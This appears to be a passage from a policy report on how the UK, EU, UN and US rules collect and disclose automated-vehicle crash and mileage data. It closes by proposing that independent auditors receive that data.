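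A freedom of information request is unlikely to help, because Britain's information law exempts material that another law bars an authority from disclosing. The minister can make regulations that allow disclosure to other people for a stated purpose. Even then, the Act contains a presumption against any disclosure that would harm a company's commercial interests, unless the regulations provide otherwise or the person disclosing the data reasonably considers the disclosure necessary for their purpose.

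The minister must publish a report every year on how authorized vehicles are performing, but the report only has to contain conclusions. Outsiders could read that the vehicles were safer than human drivers without being able to check the calculation. Inspectors may also publish safety information, but whether their investigation reports are published depends on regulations.

### Monitoring vehicles after approval

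Regulations can require the police, highway authorities and local councils to report incidents involving automated vehicles. The regulator could then compare these reports with the companies' own and estimate how many crashes are missing from both.

Suppose a company reports 180 crashes in a city, the public authorities report 60, and 54 crashes are on both lists. The company has reported 90 percent of the crashes that the authorities know about. If it reports the same share of all crashes, the estimated total is

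180 × 60 / 54 = 200

The two lists contain 186 different crashes, so about 14 more are on neither. Because the estimate depends on a sample of only 60, the true total could plausibly be from about 189 to 225. The method also assumes that crashes on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the second. Serious crashes tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low, but an analyst can reduce this error by estimating serious and minor crashes separately. The regulator could do this calculation under the British rules, but an outside researcher could do it only if regulations gave access to both lists.

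The research company TRL designed a monitoring scheme for the Department for Transport, described in *PPR2018 In-use monitoring of AVs*. Under the scheme, vehicles capture data when a defined event occurs, and the data is then retrieved and analyzed. The analysis can lead to an investigation and to action by the regulator.

Collecting data by event greatly reduces the amount of material a regulator has to review. A fleet that drives 10 million miles at an average of 20 miles per hour spends 500,000 hours on the road. If one event in every 1,000 miles triggers a 30-second recording, the regulator receives about 83 hours. However, the regulator receives only the events that trigger a recording, so a close pass that the vehicle did not detect may go unrecorded.

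Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022), in *PPR2020 In-use monitoring of AVs*, examined how pooled vehicle data could produce safety performance indicators for the same scheme. The main benefits they saw were feedback for the companies and comparison with conventional driving. The comparison would require data on mileage as well as events, because events, like crashes, need to be compared per mile driven.

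### What applied in Britain in 2026

Most of this system is not yet operating. The government opened a pilot scheme for vehicles without a safety driver in spring 2026, and the part of the Act that creates permits for automated passenger services came into force on May 15. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the rest, including authorization. Over the summer, the government consulted on ten draft safety principles, which it will have to use as the standard in its yearly report.

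Companies running pilots follow a different route. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) lists its requirements as vehicle approval and registration, a special order for the vehicle, a listing under an older law and, for passenger services, a permit. According to Shoosmiths' *Automated vehicles government launches self-driving pilot scheme*, participants must keep safety reports, report regularly and give immediate notice of safety incidents.

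A permit can also set conditions on data sharing. The Department for Transport's *Government response* to its consultation on permits postpones fines until the full Act applies, so for now the main penalties are losing the permit or having to accept tighter terms. The grounds for these include a false statement in the application, even an innocent one, serious or repeated disruption to traffic, and an unacceptable delay to an emergency worker. The last two grounds cover much of what San Francisco complained about, and a regulator would need good records of stopped vehicles to apply them.

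Cities have more leverage in Britain than in Texas, which bars them from regulating automated vehicles. A permit for a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consent that include road danger, congestion and dealings with the emergency services. An authority could consent only if the applicant promised data on all three. It would have to respond within six weeks, because silence for that long counts as consent. The authority cannot itself suspend the permit once the service is running.

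The permits give the public a little information. Operators must publish reports on their services, in particular on how they protect passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people. The draft regulations also let anyone receive open data about bus services, but an auditor could not get a crash rate from the reports or the bus data.

The rules on routine safety data are still to come. The Department for Transport sought evidence on them until March 2026 through *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). The department expects companies to report their vehicles' traffic violations regularly and suggests that anonymized data could support general safety statistics. Insurers want data to price policies and to investigate crashes that an automated vehicle may have caused between other cars. Manufacturers generally accept sharing data to settle who is liable, but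 want the amount to be proportionate to the purpose.

### Approval rules in the EU and the UN

European countries approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. For vehicles that need no driver, EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the approval authority to audit the manufacturer's safety management system and the manufacturer to report on safety once the vehicles are in service. The audit is similar in scope to those that Waymo and Aurora commissioned, but a manufacturer that fails the EU audit cannot get approval. The reports go to authorities, and researchers have no right to see them. Outsiders may also learn little from an approval, as with the Dutch regulator's confidential review of Tesla's Level 2 system.

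European countries and Britain take many of their technical rules for vehicles from UN regulations. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, requires a data storage system for automated driving. This recorder logs events such as when the driving system switches on or off and when it asks the driver to take over. After a crash, investigators can use the data to establish whether the human or the driving system was in control. They often cannot tell why the driving system failed, because the recorder does not store what the sensors detected. National law determines who may read the data.

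UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 driver assistance. Its reporting rule applies to crashes in which the system was active within the five seconds before impact, while the US federal order uses a 30-second window. If a driver takes over from a malfunctioning system eight seconds before hitting a barrier, the crash falls within the US window but not the UN one.

Regulation 171 may soon apply to more cars. Tesla has renamed "Full Self-Driving" as "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, and *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) describes how a newer version of the regulation could help the system win approval in the EU and Britain.

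A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving systems generally. The draft, as the Department for Transport described it in November 2025, provides for initial notifications, short-term reports and periodic reports, depending on what has happened. Manufacturers would send these to the approval authority with supporting data and explain any processing they had applied. That explanation could help the authority judge whether the data are reliable. For instance, an authority that knew how Ford's driver-monitoring software decided that a driver was attentive would have had reason to distrust the label. Countries were still negotiating the draft's content and timetable at that time.

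### The SELF DRIVE Act

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in the House on February 5, 2026, is the most prominent U.S. proposal. It would forbid manufacturers to sell an ADS without a safety case. The safety case would have to describe the system, its operational design domain and the company's hazard analysis, and state the criteria by which the company judged the system safe enough. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to make this requirement a federal safety standard, with a safety case for each version of the system.

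The company would show its safety case to NHTSA only on request. The bill does not require anyone to approve the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale, or an independent assessor to review it, so the first outsider to read it might be an investigator after a crash. Even so, the bill would help auditors, because the company would have to write down its argument and its own standard of safety before any crash and could not easily change either afterward.

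The bill would also create a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository and end the current federal reporting order for vehicles with an ADS, though the order would still cover Level 2 driver assistance. The repository would receive reports of crashes involving a death, transport to a hospital, an airbag deployment, a vulnerable road user or a towed vehicle. It would not receive reports of crashes with only property damage and no tow, which companies now report monthly above certain thresholds.

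A company would have to report a crash within 30 days of the crash or ten days of learning about it, whichever was later, instead of the current five days from notice. Cruise's report on its crash of October 2, 2023 would not have been due until November 1, eight days after California suspended the company's permit. NHTSA could still ask about a crash sooner, but only if it had learned of the crash some other way.

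In return, companies would have to file quarterly reports of their mileage with the ADS engaged, which NHTSA has declined to require. Outsiders could then calculate a national rate of serious crashes for every company for the first time. But the bill would require only total mileage, with a separate figure for paid service, so outsiders could not adjust the human benchmark to match where each fleet drove.

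The duty to report mileage would also end five years after NHTSA issued the rule. A company that launched in the sixth year would never have to report its mileage, even though new operators are the ones auditors would most want to watch.

A rival bill would require much more detailed mileage data. Congress.wiki's *AV Safety Data Act*, an unofficial summary of H.R. 4376, lists monthly mileage by model, software version, road type, location and whether anyone was aboard. It also lists unplanned stops, including how long each lasted and how it was resolved. The bill covers some driver-assistance cars as well. An auditor could use these data to calculate crash rates before and after a software update. However, the summary lists only crashes that injure a vulnerable road user or someone in another vehicle, so a robotaxi crash into a pole that hurt only its own passenger would apparently not count.

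A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act on February 10, 2026, by 12 votes to 11. Representative Debbie Dingell, who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no, but Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. The February text set a September 30, 2026 deadline for the repository rule, which has passed, so Congress would need to choose a new date.

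### The dispute over state reporting

The SELF DRIVE Act would bar states from requiring manufacturers to report information about any crash the repository covers. Supporters of a single national system object to what FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* calls a "patchwork" of state rules. The objection has some force for data as well as for interstate trucking, since an auditor can compare companies more easily if they all fill in the same form. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes support from an industry group that represents Waymo and resistance from unions.

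Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety on a January draft, objected to less extensive crash reporting and to the loss of accountability to state and local governments. California, for example, has rules that keep crash reports coming to the state if NHTSA ends the federal order. The bill would end the order for automated driving and would also appear to cancel those rules.

The ban covers only the crashes in the repository, so a state could apparently still demand a report on a scraped bumper but not on a death. A state could enforce a requirement identical to the federal one, though it is unclear whether it could then demand its own copy of the reports.

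The bill seems to preserve California's reports on mileage, hard braking and immobilized vehicles, since they do not concern covered crashes and the bill expressly leaves congestion management to the states. California's mileage reports could then outlast the federal ones. But the bill would also stop a state from prohibiting the sale of a vehicle, "in whole or in part", if its maker has a safety case. Companies could argue that a permit requirement is a partial prohibition. If a court agreed, the DMV would lose its strongest means of making companies report, which is the power to suspend their permits.

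State agencies would get timely access to the federal crash data, but they would have to follow federal confidentiality rules. The bill would also exempt the data they received from disclosure under federal information law. This access is a poor substitute for a separate report, because a state that relies on the federal file would miss anything the file omits. Cruise had to account for one crash to several authorities, and California learned of the dragging from another agency. If Cruise had reported to only one agency, there would have been fewer chances to discover a misleading account.

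### Adding independent auditors as recipients

| Rules | What a company must provide | Who receives it | Main penalty | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act (full force expected late 2027) | Routine data under its authorization or license; answers to information notices | The minister, and any public bodies or businesses the rules name | Fines, loss of authorization, prison for individuals | The government's yearly conclusions |
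| UK passenger permits (since May 2026) | Data that the permit specifies | Authorities or businesses that the permit names | Suspension or loss of the permit | Operators' reports on passenger care; open bus data |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Evidence for a safety management audit; reports in service | Authorities | Refusal or loss of approval | No right of access |
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | A recorder in each car | Those whom national law allows to read it | Refusal or loss of approval | No right of access |
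| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Crash reports, with a five-second window | Approval authorities | Refusal or loss of approval | No right of access |
| SELF DRIVE Act (US bill) | A safety case on request; serious crashes; quarterly mileage | NHTSA, with crash data also open to state agencies | Civil penalties | Repository data, except confidential information |

None of these rules names independent auditors as recipients. Britain might need little new law to add them. The Act lists public authorities and private businesses among those a company may have to share data with, but it does not say the list is complete. Regulations could also let the regulator give auditors the data it holds. In the United States, Congress could give accredited researchers access on terms similar to those the SELF DRIVE Act offers state agencies.

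The most immediate benefit would be that accredited researchers could check the regulator's calculations. One of them could have found the gaps in the mileage records behind NHTSA's claim about Tesla's Autosteer without suing for the data. Regulators also have a stake in the vehicles they approve, because a finding that an approved robotaxi is dangerous reflects badly on the regulator but not on an outside auditor.

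A British auditor who received protected data would come under the same ban on disclosure as an official. Regulations that grant access would also have to let the auditor publish crash rates, methods and conclusions without the company's consent, while keeping raw logs and engineering secrets private. Otherwise, an auditor who discovered that a company had left out a tenth of its crashes could tell only the regulator.

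Sharing the data with more recipients would increase the chance of a leak. British data protection law would still apply, and the existing offense would cover an auditor who sold a company's secrets to a rival. Auditors could also work on the regulator's computers and take away only totals. Some companies might still write more guarded reports, though the penalties for misleading ones would limit how guarded they could be.

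Someone would also have to choose and pay the auditors. If companies did both, the audits would have the same conflicts of interest as voluntary ones. The British government intends to charge for passenger permits once the full Act is in force, and an insurer said in response to its consultation that operators could reasonably contribute to the cost of monitoring. Part of such a fee could pay for audits. The regulator, or preferably a body that had not approved the vehicles, would assign the auditor.

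The law would also have to specify which data companies must keep. California requires companies to save sensor data only for collisions, so an auditor looking for missed crashes would also need logs of ordinary driving, at least from a random sample of vehicles and days that the company could not predict.
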